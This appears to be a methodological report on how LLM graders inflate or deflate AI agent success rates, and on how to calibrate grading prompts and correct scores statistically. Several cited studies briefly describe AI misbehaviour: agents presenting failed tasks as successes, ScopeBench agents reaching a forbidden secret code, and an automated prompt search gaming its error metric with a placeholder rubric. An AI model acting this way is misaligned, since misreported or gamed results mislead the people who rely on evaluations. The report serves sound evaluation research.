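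Testing a grader on known successes is just as important as testing it on known failures, because a grader that rejects everything will catch every planted failure. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested graders on agent runs with planted faults and on clean runs. One small grader raised a false alarm on every clean run, while a larger one raised none. Testing only on the faulty runs could have made the small grader look excellent.

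Planted failures can show that a grader is lenient, but a grader that catches them isn't necessarily strict enough. In the trivia study described earlier, GPT-4 Turbo caught nearly all the answers that named the wrong thing but only about a third of the incomplete ones. The planted failures should therefore resemble the mistakes that agents make. Even then, the share of planted failures that the grader passes is not its false-pass rate on the actual test, because the mix of mistakes there is different.

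Sometimes the verdict counts alone expose an error. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a trivia test in which a small model apparently got every question right at first. The grader's 200 verdicts included 190 "correct" and no "incorrect", even though the researchers had already read some wrong answers. Their software searched each verdict for the word "CORRECT", which also appears inside "INCORRECT".

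### Changing one prompt at a time

Those researchers had saved the model's answers, so they could fix the software and grade everything again in minutes. Saved outputs also let an evaluator test a grading prompt on its own. If the tested model's outputs, the grader model and its settings stay the same, any change in score beyond the grader's normal variation comes from the new prompt. To test a task prompt or a simulated-user prompt, the evaluator has to generate new outputs but should keep the grading prompt fixed.

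A large change in the score shows that it depends on the prompt's wording, but doesn't show which version is right. In the earlier experiment with worked examples, a grader's acceptance rate rose from under 60% to 86%, and only the human labels showed that the higher figure was wrong. A stable score doesn't prove accuracy either, since both prompts can produce the same error. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found graders that gave nearly the same verdicts when rerun but strongly favoured an answer because of its position in a pair. Swapping the two answers reveals this bias.

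The information in a prompt can matter as much as its wording. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a grader flagged 54% of correct answers as wrong when it saw the question and answer but not the relevant source material, 20% when it saw only the answer, and 15% when it had the relevant material.

The researchers also gave a grader the wrong document as a placebo. The share of errors it caught rose from 61% to 76%, but false alarms also rose, from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The grader was flagging more errors without having any more relevant information. With the right document, it caught 92% of the errors and raised only 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer. An evaluator who measured only the errors caught would have credited the wrong document with a real improvement.

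Changing one element of the grading setup can also confirm the cause of an error found through human labels. In the SQL audit, Liu and colleagues attributed 98 of the 148 false rejections to one mistake. The grader received a preview of the query's results that included codes such as "E" and "z". It treated only A to D as valid grades and rejected the query for including the others, although the question didn't require excluding them. When the researchers removed the preview, the grader accepted 93 of the 98, but it also became too lenient with bad queries. The diagnosis is therefore fairly secure for these cases, even though a second model's classifications of the errors agreed only moderately with the researchers'.

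### Comparing the score with an independent outcome

Some tasks leave evidence that doesn't depend on the grader, such as a database entry, a finished file or a maintainer's decision to accept code. If that evidence exactly matches the evaluator's definition of success, it can be better than a human label. More often it covers only some of the tasks or measures something slightly different. A maintainer may reject working code because it is hard to read or adds a feature the project doesn't want, so the gap between a grader's pass rate and the acceptance rate isn't all inflation.

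ScopeBench shows the value of partial evidence. In 46 of the runs that the grader flagged, the secret code appeared in the agent's tool output, although the agent never submitted it. These were certain violations, and the grader caught them all. The other 285 flagged runs contained no such proof, so this result is weak evidence of how well the grader handles subtler cases.

For questions with known answers, an answer key can serve as the independent outcome. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) checked four graders against an answer key on factual questions. At their default settings, the graders accepted 62–87% of all answers and 18–55% of the wrong ones.

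Two overall success rates for the same outputs can be enough to reveal false passes. If a reliable check finds that 60% of the outputs are successes and the grader accepts 69%, the grader must have passed at least 9 of every 40 failures. Its false-pass rate is therefore at least 22.5%, and higher if it also rejected some successes. The office grader's false-pass rate is 30%.

The outcome check needs testing too. Caban describes a rule that accepts any answer containing "Paris" to a question about the capital of France, including "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is". The rule will give the same wrong verdict every time, so repeating it can't expose the problem. Code tests can also be incomplete. Caban cites a finding that adding test cases changed 41% of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard.

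### When the simulator and the grader are both wrong

Labels on finished conversations can't replace the comparison with real users, so an evaluator may have to combine evidence about several layers. Caban's heuristic from the first section gives the tasks, the simulated user and the grading each a validity between 0 and 1, and treats their product as an upper limit:

V_total ≤ V1 × V2 × V3

V1 describes how well the tasks represent the intended ability. V2 describes how closely results with simulated users match results with real users. V3 describes how well the grader agrees with an independent reference, as measured by a coefficient such as kappa.

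The model doesn't describe how inflation builds up. Suppose the office agent succeeds 50% of the time with real colleagues and 60% with simulated ones. The lenient grader turns the 60% into 69%, for a total inflation of 19 points. If the grader makes errors at the same rates in both settings, the two sources combine like this:

total inflation = J × simulation inflation + grading inflation at the true success rate

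For this grader, Youden's J is 0.65, so the simulator contributes 0.65 × 10 = 6.5 points. The grader contributes another 12.5. These terms add, and either can be negative. With the strict grader from the first section, which accepts 80% of successes and 5% of failures, the agent would score exactly 50%, which is the correct score even though the simulator and the grader would both be wrong.

Using kappa for V3 also makes Caban's formula treat the lenient, strict and mixed graders in the earlier table alike. All three have a kappa of 0.6, but they report scores from 30% to 70%.

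The product may not be an upper limit on validity. Caban argues that when one company's models do all three jobs, their shared biases make the true validity lower than the product. That can happen, but the true validity can also be higher, because errors can overlap. Suppose validity means the share of items that are sound, 30% of the tasks are faulty and 25% of the verdicts are wrong. If all the wrong verdicts fall on faulty tasks, 70% of the items are sound, while the product is 52.5%.

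Caban's estimates for real tests also need careful reading. The V1 of 0.62 for τ-bench's retail tasks comes from the do-nothing agent's 38% pass rate on the airline tasks. The agent's 6% pass rate on the retail tasks would give a V1 of 0.94, raising V1 × V2 for Standard American English speakers from 0.55 to 0.83. Caban doesn't calculate a total for any of the five test configurations examined. Three of the four benchmarks grade with fixed rules, so there is no agreement between raters to measure. The fourth uses a language-model grader on some tasks, and nobody has published a comparison of its verdicts with human ones.

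A good result at one layer gives no information about the others, so evaluators should measure the size and direction of each error in percentage points. They can also measure the combined effect without modeling how the layers interact, by having real users work with the agent on a sample of tasks and having experts label the results blind.

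## How is a grading prompt calibrated, and how well does it work?

The published gains from calibrating a grading prompt are modest. Revising the prompt raised the grader's agreement with people in some studies and had no effect in others. In one case, it turned a grader that was far too strict into one that was too lenient. Switching to a better grader model sometimes helped much more than rewriting the prompt.

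### The procedure, step by step

For the office agent, the developer would work through these steps:

1. Write down what counts as success. The office managers decide in advance on questions such as whether a letter to a supplier can leave out the order number.
2. Label examples. Two managers judge each of 300 results separately, without seeing the grader's verdicts. They then discuss their disagreements and write down the rule that settled each one.
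3. Split the labels. The developer uses 200 for revising the prompt and sets aside the other 100 as the held-out set. All attempts at the same task go on the same side, so the held-out set contains no near-copies of results the developer has studied.
4. Sort the grader's mistakes. The developer runs the grader on the 200 results, separates false passes from false rejections, and groups each by cause, such as believing the agent's closing message or overlooking a missing attachment.
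5. Revise the prompt to fix the most common cause. The developer makes one change at a time and reruns the grader on all 200 results, because a change that removes one kind of mistake can add another.
6. Freeze the prompt, along with the grader model, its settings and the records it receives.
7. Run the frozen grader once on the held-out set and publish the counts of both kinds of error.
8. Repeat the check with new labels when the grader model or the tested agents change.

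If the developer revises the prompt again after step 7, the next test needs new held-out labels.

The people who label the examples need to know the subject. The RAND study *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) included a small pilot with non-experts. Three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology graded 48 answers to specialist biology questions, using the biologists' rubric. Their scores were no closer to the biologists' than GPT-4.1's were. On school essays, three administrative assistants were slightly less accurate than GPT-4.1. The pilot is too small to settle much, but it suggests that tuning a grader to match non-experts could make it worse.

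### A vague prompt and a revised one

Suppose one of the office tasks is to cancel an order and write to the supplier about it. A vague grading prompt might read:

> Here is a task and a transcript of an agent's work on it. Did the agent complete the task successfully? Answer "pass" or "fail".

After labelling results and sorting the grader's mistakes, the developer might arrive at this version:

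> The agent had to cancel order 4471 with Harlow Paper and write to the supplier about it. You have the order records from before and after the attempt, the sent-mail folder, and the agent's closing message. Treat the closing message as a claim, not as evidence.
>
> Reference result: Order 4471 has the status "cancelled", and no other order has changed. The sent-mail folder contains an email to Harlow Paper that gives the order number, cancels the order and asks for the £180 deposit back. Accept any wording with the same meaning.
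>
> For each part of the reference result, first quote the record or the line of the email that settles it. If you find nothing, write "no evidence". Only then choose a level:
>
> - 3: Every part is present and correct.
> - 2: Every part is present, with a slip that needs no follow-up, such as a misspelled name.
> - 1: The agent cancelled the order, but the email lacks something, such as the request for the deposit.
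> - 0: Order 4471 is still open, another order has changed, or the agent sent no email.
> - Cannot tell: A record you need is missing or unreadable.
>
> Levels 2 and 3 pass. Levels 0 and 1 fail.

The new prompt replaces "successfully" with criteria that the managers have agreed on. It breaks the reference result into parts because graders often pass incomplete answers even when they have the correct one to compare with. The line about wording guards against rejecting correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a grader that rejected an agent's correct explanation of a faulty contract clause because it lacked a phrase from the reference.

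Most of this prompt can stay the same for every task, but somebody has to supply the reference result for each one. With 1,000 tasks, that probably takes more work than any other part of the change.

Support for a "cannot tell" option comes more from reasoning than from measurement. Without it, a grader with missing records has to guess, and a lenient grader will usually guess "pass". The developer should send "cannot tell" results to a manager instead of dropping them, because dropping them raises the score if failed attempts leave incomplete records more often than successful ones do.

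### Fifty revisions of one prompt

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) describes a real calibration in detail. The researchers were producing training data in which a model comments on a document in light of a written set of values, and they needed a grader to judge the comments. Six of them wrote 120 reviews of 83 comments, using the same rubric as the grader. The rubric rated four qualities, such as relevance and tone, from 1 to 5. The grader accepted a comment if its ratings averaged at least 4 and none was 2 or lower.

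The researchers set aside a quarter of the documents and revised the grading prompt about 50 times with help from a Claude Opus 4.6 agent. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, rose from 0.37 to 0.55, and the grader's accept-or-reject verdicts matched the reviewers' about 80% of the time.

It is hard to say how much of that gain is real. The kappa of a single unchanged prompt could vary by about 0.13 between runs, and the whole gain was 0.18. If the random variation has a standard deviation of 0.04, the best of 50 equally good prompts will beat their average by about 0.09 through luck alone. To guard against this, Minder and colleagues tested one change at a time, ignored small movements in kappa, and rejected edits that produced the right score for the wrong reason. But they report no separate kappa for the held-out quarter, which contained only about 20 comments, and they describe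 their calibration figures as illustrative.

They then froze the grader and used it to tune prompts for four candidate models and to choose one of the models. The grader accepted 95.4% of the chosen model's comments. The reviewers themselves might have accepted fewer, because the tuning favoured comments that satisfied this particular grader.

### Standards that move during labelling

The reviewers' standards also changed during the project. Minder and colleagues added and discussed reviews while still rewriting the guidelines. When a discussion contradicted an individual review, they treated the discussion as the reference. They calculated some of the agreement figures after the reviews were final.

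This is hard to avoid, because real outputs raise cases that the written definition doesn't cover. The office managers might pass letters without an order number until a supplier calls to ask which order they mean. From then on, they fail such letters, but their first 100 labels still follow the old rule. No prompt can match both sets of labels, and the developer may waste many revisions trying.

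The managers' labels can also drift towards the grader's. If the managers read its explanations and adopt its view, agreement rises even though the prompt hasn't improved. The developer can reduce both problems by having the managers settle their rules on a first batch, relabel that batch under the final rules, and then label the held-out set without seeing any verdicts.

### Six rounds and one small gain

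Wahi describes a calibration in which a grader rated the code in 54 software directories from 1 to 5. The grader was too generous about serious defects. It gave 4 for robustness to a service that kept allocating memory without releasing it, which a human expert had given 1. Six versions of the prompt produced these results:

| Round | Change to the grading prompt | Exact matches with the reference, out of 54 | Average error in points |
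|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions to reduce leniency | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Limits on the score for code with memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Added verification steps | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limits on the score for event subscriptions left open | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score instead of after it | 28 | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that an output format can make a grader write its reasons before its score, whereas the grader can ignore advice in a rubric. A grader that gives its score first may then just justify it. Wahi's conclusion is plausible and fits Advani's finding that a checklist barely helped graders detect false successes.

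The numbers are too small to prove it, though. Rounds 2 to 5 differ from the original by at most two directories. Round 6 gained five matches over round 5, but even if the change fixed five directories and spoiled none, chance would produce such a one-sided result about 6% of the time. The lower average error adds some support. The reference is also weak, because senior engineers scored only 15 of the directories and a model tuned to their scores labelled the other 39. A revision that brought the grader closer to people but further from that model could have looked like a failure.

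The same project shows how a prompt can overfit, meaning it fits the examples used to revise it better than it fits new ones. Wahi tuned the prompt on the 15 directories that the engineers had scored, and it matched 12 of those scores (80%). It matched 16 of the other 39 (41%), for 52% over all 54. Some of the drop may come from the change of reference labels, and only a held-out set of human scores could separate that effect from overfitting.

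Overfitting usually comes from narrow rules, and a rule that fixes only one labelled example is rarely worth keeping. If the developer of the office agent sees that the grader marked a bad letter to Harlow Paper as a pass and adds a rule about Harlow Paper, agreement on the 200 development results goes up, but the rule doesn't help the grader judge letters to other suppliers.

### Letting software rewrite the prompt

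Dev and colleagues compared the experts' original rubrics with several automatic ways of improving them. One had a model rewrite the rubric with more detailed instructions. Another used a software library called DSPy to search for the wording that worked best on examples that models had written and scored. Two others split the grading into smaller parts. The tests covered school essays, replies to harmful requests, biology answers, and records of agents ordering DNA online.

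The table gives GPT-4.1's average distance from the experts' scores, rescaled so that tests with different scales are comparable. Lower is better.

| Grading prompt | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Rewritten by a model | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| Optimised with DSPy | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |
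| Split into weighted criteria | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| One required item at a time | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |

The plain rubric was the best or close to the best almost everywhere, and the exceptions were mostly smaller models. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers fell from 0.263 to 0.155 when it checked one required item at a time, probably because it could not reliably apply a long list of criteria at once.

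The report's main figure, a cut in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from comparing models such as GPT-4.1 with weaker graders that used the same rubric. It therefore measures the benefit of a better model rather than a better prompt. The error measure also counts scores that are too high and too low alike, so a lower error doesn't necessarily mean that scores became less inflated.

Dev and colleagues suspect that the rewritten rubrics added noise and that the optimised prompts overfitted to the artificial examples. But some of the failures look more like a fault in the prompt. On the harmful requests, four of the five graders had an error of 0.436 or 0.437 with the rewritten rubric. Different models are unlikely to have such similar errors unless they all give nearly the same score to everything. Either way, the results are evidence against rewriting prompts without checking them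 on real human labels. They provide little evidence about revising a prompt to correct mistakes that people have found, because none of the methods did that.

Wahi reports a clearer case of an automatic search going wrong. A model revising a grading prompt replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The grader's replies no longer contained ratings, so the software filled in a 3 every time. On average, a 3 was closer to the experts' scores than the grader's original ratings had been, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the software selected the placeholder prompt. A person found the problem by checking the result.

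### Fixing one error and creating the opposite one

Revising a prompt can fix the mistake it targets and still leave a poor grader. In the text-to-SQL audit described earlier, GPT-4o-mini rejected most of the good database queries, often because the preview of the results contained unfamiliar codes. Liu and colleagues tried four new prompts on the same 234 queries.

| Grading prompt | Good queries rejected | Bad queries passed | Kappa |
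|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 14% | 0.04 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4% | 71% | 0.32 |
| Explicit rubric | 11% | 58% | 0.33 |
| No preview of the results | 7% | 60% | 0.37 |
| Variant labelled "strict" | 7% | 74% | 0.23 |

All four prompts almost eliminated the original error, but with them the grader passed most of the bad queries. There were only 42 bad queries, so the differences between the four prompts are uncertain, but the grader's errors clearly changed direction.

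The overall score alone doesn't show whether the explicit rubric solved the problem. With that prompt, the grader passed about 83% of the queries, close to the 82% that people had accepted, but this match depends on most of the queries being good. If half of them were bad, the same error rates would give a score of about 74% instead of 50%.

Attempts to fix a lenient grader can likewise make it too strict. The strict office prompt from the first section gives the right verdict on 860 of the 1,000 results, ten more than the lenient prompt, but the score it produces is ten points too low. A developer who counted only false passes would see a large improvement and miss the false failures.

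### When the prompt isn't causing the error

Sorting mistakes by cause also shows whether a new prompt can help. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, translated the GAIA2 test from English into ten other languages. In the test, AI agents carry out tasks on a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. Fixed rules check most of an agent's actions, and a language model grades the free text, such as the final answer.

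The original grading prompt contained only English examples, so the researchers rewrote it to suit other languages. On 462 English runs, the new prompt changed one verdict when the grader model stayed the same. Kappa was between 0.71 and 0.73 for both prompts with both grader models.

The wording of a grading prompt may still matter in English, because fixed rules decided most of these verdicts before the grader's opinion could affect them. With either prompt, the system's pass rate was 10 or 11 points below people's. On the 153 runs where the grader affected the verdict, however, the two rates were within about a point of each other and kappa was at least 0.93. Almost all the understatement therefore came from the fixed rules, and no grading prompt could have corrected it.

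With the new prompt, kappa on those 153 runs was between 0.89 and 0.97 in the other ten languages. Caciolai and colleagues don't report kappa for the old prompt in those languages, so the benefit of the rewrite there is unknown.

### Is it better to replace the grader?

For the database queries, a better grading model helped much more than a better prompt. With the original prompt, kappa rose from 0.04 with GPT-4o-mini to 0.63 with GPT-5.4 mini, 0.71 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.72 with the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The best new prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's kappa only to 0.37. Liu and colleagues estimate that Qwen costs about 1/300 as much per verdict as Opus, so a better grader doesn't have to be expensive. It can still be lenient, though, as GPT-5.4 mini rejected only 5% of the good queries but passed 36% of the bad ones.

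A larger or newer model isn't always more accurate, however. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared graders from the same model family on four sets of human judgments. The table shows how often the smallest and largest Qwen3 models agreed with people.

| Set of judgments | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, pairs with a deliberately misleading answer | 46.3% | 67.8% |
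| Chatbot Arena, users' preferences | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| PandaLM, general instructions | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Judge's Verdict, technical answers on a three-level scale | 59.5% | 53.0% |

The larger model was clearly better on the first two sets, but the differences on the other two were small enough to be due to chance. Successive releases of another model, MiniMax M2, showed no reliable improvement on any of the four sets. In three of the sets, the grader picks the better of two answers, so the results may not apply to pass-or-fail grading.

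The better graders still had some biases. MiniMax M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. A developer who replaces the grader therefore has to measure the new grader's errors, and shouldn't compare new scores with old ones unless the new grader has also graded the old outputs.

### Why majority votes add little

Another common idea is to run the grader several times and take the majority verdict. This works well if the mistakes are independent. If the office grader is right 85% of the time, the majority of five independent votes would be right 97% of the time. But if the grader misjudges a letter once, it will probably misjudge it again, so voting helps less than that figure suggests.

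Yang and colleagues use a simple model of this effect. Let p be the grader's accuracy and ρ the correlation between its errors on repeated votes. Each output has its own probability q that a vote on it will be right, and q varies between outputs according to a beta distribution with these parameters:

α = p(1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1)

When ρ is close to 0, every output has nearly the same q, so repeated votes behave independently. When ρ is close to 1, the grader is almost always right on some outputs and almost always wrong on the rest. The majority's accuracy is the chance that most votes are right, averaged over all values of q. For the office grader, the majority of five votes would be right 85.6% of the time if ρ were 0.7, and 85.0% if it were 0.95.

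Yang and colleagues measured correlations in this range on LLMBar, from 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax graders and from 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 graders. Their model predicted the accuracy of the majority vote to within two points. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. That grader was poorly suited to voting anyway, because voting helps only a grader that is right more than half the time. Repeated votes can still reduce random variation between runs, but they won't remove a consistent bias towards "pass".

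Combining different models also did worse than it would have if their errors were independent. In the database audit, adding GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.4 mini lowered kappa from 0.63 to 0.57 at best. The two disagreed on 154 queries, and GPT-5.4 mini was right on 142 of them, so GPT-4o-mini mostly added mistakes. A majority vote of the three better graders reached a kappa of 0.73, barely above the 0.72 of the best one alone.

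Disagreement between good graders is more useful as a signal that a person should check the result. When Liu and colleagues accepted only unanimous verdicts from the three better graders, kappa was 0.79 on the 90% of queries that remained. This figure leaves out the queries the graders found hardest and doesn't reflect any improvement in their accuracy. To report a headline number for all the queries, people would have to label the other 10% and include those labels. For the office agent, a similar rate of disagreement would mean that the managers had to label about 100 results in every test of 1,000.

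## Can an inflated score be corrected after grading?

An evaluator who knows how often a grader makes each kind of mistake can estimate the true success rate from the reported score. The estimate is usually much less precise than the reported score appears, and it can be badly wrong if the error rates were measured on a different model's outputs. When people have labelled some of the tested system's own outputs, another method usually gives a better estimate.

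### Working back from the reported score

A grader's expected score is p = (1 − q0) + (q1 + q0 − 1)θ, where θ is the true success rate, q1 the sensitivity and q0 the specificity. To recover θ, the evaluator subtracts the 1 − q0 that an agent with no successes would still score, then divides by Youden's J, which is q1 + q0 − 1:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q1 + q0 − 1)

A grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 would give a score of 30% to an agent that always fails. If the grader reports 42%, subtracting that 30% leaves 12 points, and dividing them by 0.6 gives a true rate of 20%. The same steps turn the office agent's 69% into the 60% that the managers found.

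Lee and colleagues credit the formula to Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. A test that flags some healthy people makes a rare disease look more common than it is, just as a lenient grader inflates the success rate on hard tasks.

The Rogan–Gladen correction adjusts only the overall score and can't show which passes are false. It also doesn't correct errors from other prompts. In the earlier example, the office agent succeeds 60% of the time with simulated colleagues but 50% with real ones, so the corrected score is 60%, still ten points too high.

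Chance can also push the corrected score outside the possible range. If the same grader happens to report 28%, the formula gives −3%, which Lee and colleagues would round up to zero. If J is zero, the formula divides by zero, so no correction is possible.

### How uncertain is the corrected score?

The evaluator has to estimate the reported score, the sensitivity and the specificity from samples, and each estimate adds uncertainty. If the grader marks n outputs, and people have checked its verdicts on m1 successes and m0 failures, the variance of the corrected score is approximately:

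[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² · q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / J²

Each term is the sampling variance of a proportion, weighted by how strongly that proportion affects the result. A one-point error in the specificity estimate moves the corrected score by (1 − θ)/J points. On hard tasks, θ is small, so errors in specificity affect the corrected score most.

Suppose the grader reports 42% on 1,000 outputs, and people have checked 100 successes and 100 failures.

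| Source of uncertainty | Term in the formula | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Reported score, from 1,000 outputs | 0.00024 | 15% |
| Specificity, from 100 failures | 0.00134 | 83% |
| Sensitivity, from 100 successes | 0.00004 | 2% |

Dividing the total by J² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 6.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 33%. The reported 42% had a margin of only three points either way. Grading a million more outputs would shrink the corrected score's margin from 13 points to 12, whereas knowing the error rates exactly would shrink it to five.

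The simple formula works poorly with few labels, so Lee and colleagues recommend adding one or two imaginary successes and failures to each count. This adjustment moves the interval to about 5% to 32%. In their simulations, the adjusted intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at every level tested.

They also tried the method on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini was the grader, and they used a tenth of the human votes to measure its errors. Across six models, the intervals contained the win rate from the remaining human votes 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

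### How to divide the labels

Since most of the uncertainty in the example comes from specificity, checking more failures and fewer successes would help. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each to get rough error rates, then aiming for this ratio of failures to successes:

m0 / m1 ≈ (1/p − 1) · √[(1 − q0) / (1 − q1)]

Here the ratio is 2.4, so a budget of 200 labels would cover about 141 failures and 59 successes. The margin falls from 13.2 points to 11.6.

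The rule is an approximation for accurate graders, and it uses the reported score in place of the true success rate. With a lenient grader, it assigns too few labels to failures. Minimising the variance formula directly assigns about 172 labels to failures and 28 to successes, for a margin of 11.1 points.

A random sample of 200 from this agent would already contain about 160 failures and 40 successes, giving a margin of 11.2 points, so careful allocation gains almost nothing. It helps more when the evaluator can choose from outputs that people have already labelled.

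A random sample of 200 labels also measures the success rate directly. Counting the successes in it gives a margin of 5.5 points, half that of the corrected score, so the evaluator would do better to ignore this grader.

Lee and colleagues calculate that, if a grader is equally good at recognising successes and failures, it must be right more than about 85% of the time for the corrected score to be more precise than a simple count of the same number of labels, even with unlimited graded outputs. At 90% accuracy, the correction is more precise only for true success rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

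The Rogan–Gladen correction is therefore most attractive when the labels already exist. An evaluator could measure a grader's error rates once and use them to correct the scores of the next ten models without further human work. This saves the most money, but it works only if the grader has the same error rates on every model.

### Error rates that belong to another model

Suppose an evaluator measures a specificity of 0.7 on an old model's outputs, but the grader's specificity on a new model is 0.6. If the new model succeeds 20% of the time, the grader reports 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 50%. Correcting with the old specificity gives 33%. That is closer to the true rate, but with the same numbers of outputs and labels as before, the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 45% and excludes 20%. Labeling more of the old model's outputs would narrow the interval, but it would still be centered near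 33%.

Lee and colleagues assume that a grader's verdict depends only on whether the output is right. They defend this by pointing out that evaluators normally use the same grader and prompt for the labelled outputs and for the test. But specificity is an average over different kinds of failure, and a new model can change the mix. Suppose a grader catches 90% of the failures that an agent admits and 50% of those it presents as successes. The grader's specificity is then 70% for an agent that admits half its failures and 60% for one that admits a quarter. In the customer-service study described earlier, models differed even more than these two agents in how often they presented failures as successes.

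Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length and style can also affect verdicts and discuss letting the error rates depend on those features. An evaluator would then need enough labels to estimate the rates for each kind of output.

Fiedler derives the size of the error when an evaluator borrows error rates from an old model:

error = [θ · (change in q1) − (1 − θ) · (change in q0)] / J

Each change is the new model's rate minus the old one's, and J is the old model's value. In the example, specificity falls by 0.1, so the error is 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.6, or about 13 points. With a J of 0.2, the same fall would cause an error of 40 points.

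Error rates can also go out of date when the evaluator edits the grading prompt. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, removed the list of valid scores from a prompt for rating summaries. About 30% of the ratings moved by one point on average, although agreement with people changed much less.

### Adding the average difference between people and the grader

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the score without estimating sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of the tested agent's own results. The evaluator subtracts the grader's pass rate on that sample from the human pass rate, then adds the difference to the grader's score on the other results. If people pass 60% of the sample and the grader passes 68%, the difference is −8 points, and a reported 69% becomes 61%.

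A later version, PPI++, controls how much the grader's verdicts count:

estimate = people's pass rate on the sample + λ × (grader's pass rate on the other results − grader's pass rate on the sample)

With λ = 1, this is the original method. With λ = 0, the evaluator ignores the grader and counts only the human labels. When graded outputs are plentiful, the most precise choice of λ is roughly θ(1 − θ)J / [p(1 − p)], so a worse grader gets less weight. The Rogan–Gladen correction instead divides by J, which magnifies sampling errors when the grader is poor.

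The table applies the variance formulas to an agent with a true success rate of 20%. People label 200 of its results, chosen at random, and the grader also marks 1,000 others.

| Method | Margin with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 | Margin with both at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Count the human labels alone | ±5.5 points | ±5.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±11.2 points | ±4.4 points |
| Add the average difference (λ = 1) | ±7.1 points | ±4.0 points |
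| PPI++ | ±5.0 points | ±3.5 points |

PPI++ is the most precise in both cases, but the lenient grader's 1,000 verdicts are worth only about 50 extra human labels, while the more accurate grader's are worth about 310.

This advantage depends on the labelled outputs having about the same success rate as the test outputs. If the 200 labels came from an agent that succeeds half the time, the average difference with the lenient grader would be −10 points. Adding that to a reported 42% gives 32%, but the true rate is 20%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 20%, because only the share of successes has changed, not the grader's error rates. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the labelled outputs had a different success rate from the test.

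So the average difference works best when people can label a random sample from every system under test, and the Rogan–Gladen correction is better when the labels come from an easier or harder set but the grader's error rates are the same on both sets. Fiedler shows that PPI++ can't combine the two advantages. It can use one model's labels for another without bias only if λ equals 1/J, which turns it into the Rogan–Gladen correction.

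### Comparing two models

Fiedler tested these methods on the Gemma and Qwen answers to MMLU-Pro described earlier. A third of the questions supplied the labels, and the rest formed the test. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points when Mistral Large is the grader, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
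| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

Using Qwen's error rates for both models made the comparison worse than no correction. When two models share error rates, the specificity terms cancel, and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. For biology, that is −12.7 / 0.38, or about −33. If the grader scores the worse model higher, sharing error rates can therefore never reverse the order, and it exaggerates that model's lead.

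Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the biology interval then spanned more than 100 points. This method also used twice as many labels as the shared correction, while the PPI++ results in the table used the same total number. PPI++ did well on mathematics. On biology, it identified the right winner but overstated the lead, and its interval missed the true value. Fiedler used a single random split of the questions, so an unlucky set of labels may explain part of that error.

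On the law questions, Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma's answers, but only 33% were right. With labels for Gemma's own answers, the Rogan–Gladen correction gave 2% (interval 0% to 38%) and PPI++ gave 37% (interval 32% to 42%). The grader's J was only 0.14, so the Rogan–Gladen correction multiplied any sampling error in the reported score by about seven.

The grader inflated Qwen's law score by about the same amount, so the raw difference between the models was 2.5 points, almost exactly the true 2.6. A reader who saw only the difference could not have told that both scores were more than twice as high as they should have been.

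The experiment's design may have made the grader look worse than it was. Mistral Large saw each model's reasoning without the final letter and had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, but the labels recorded only whether the final letter was right. If a model reached the right letter through faulty reasoning, a grader that correctly rejected the reasoning still counted as wrong. A prompt that asked the grader to judge whether the final letter was right would probably have produced a higher J and a more stable correction.

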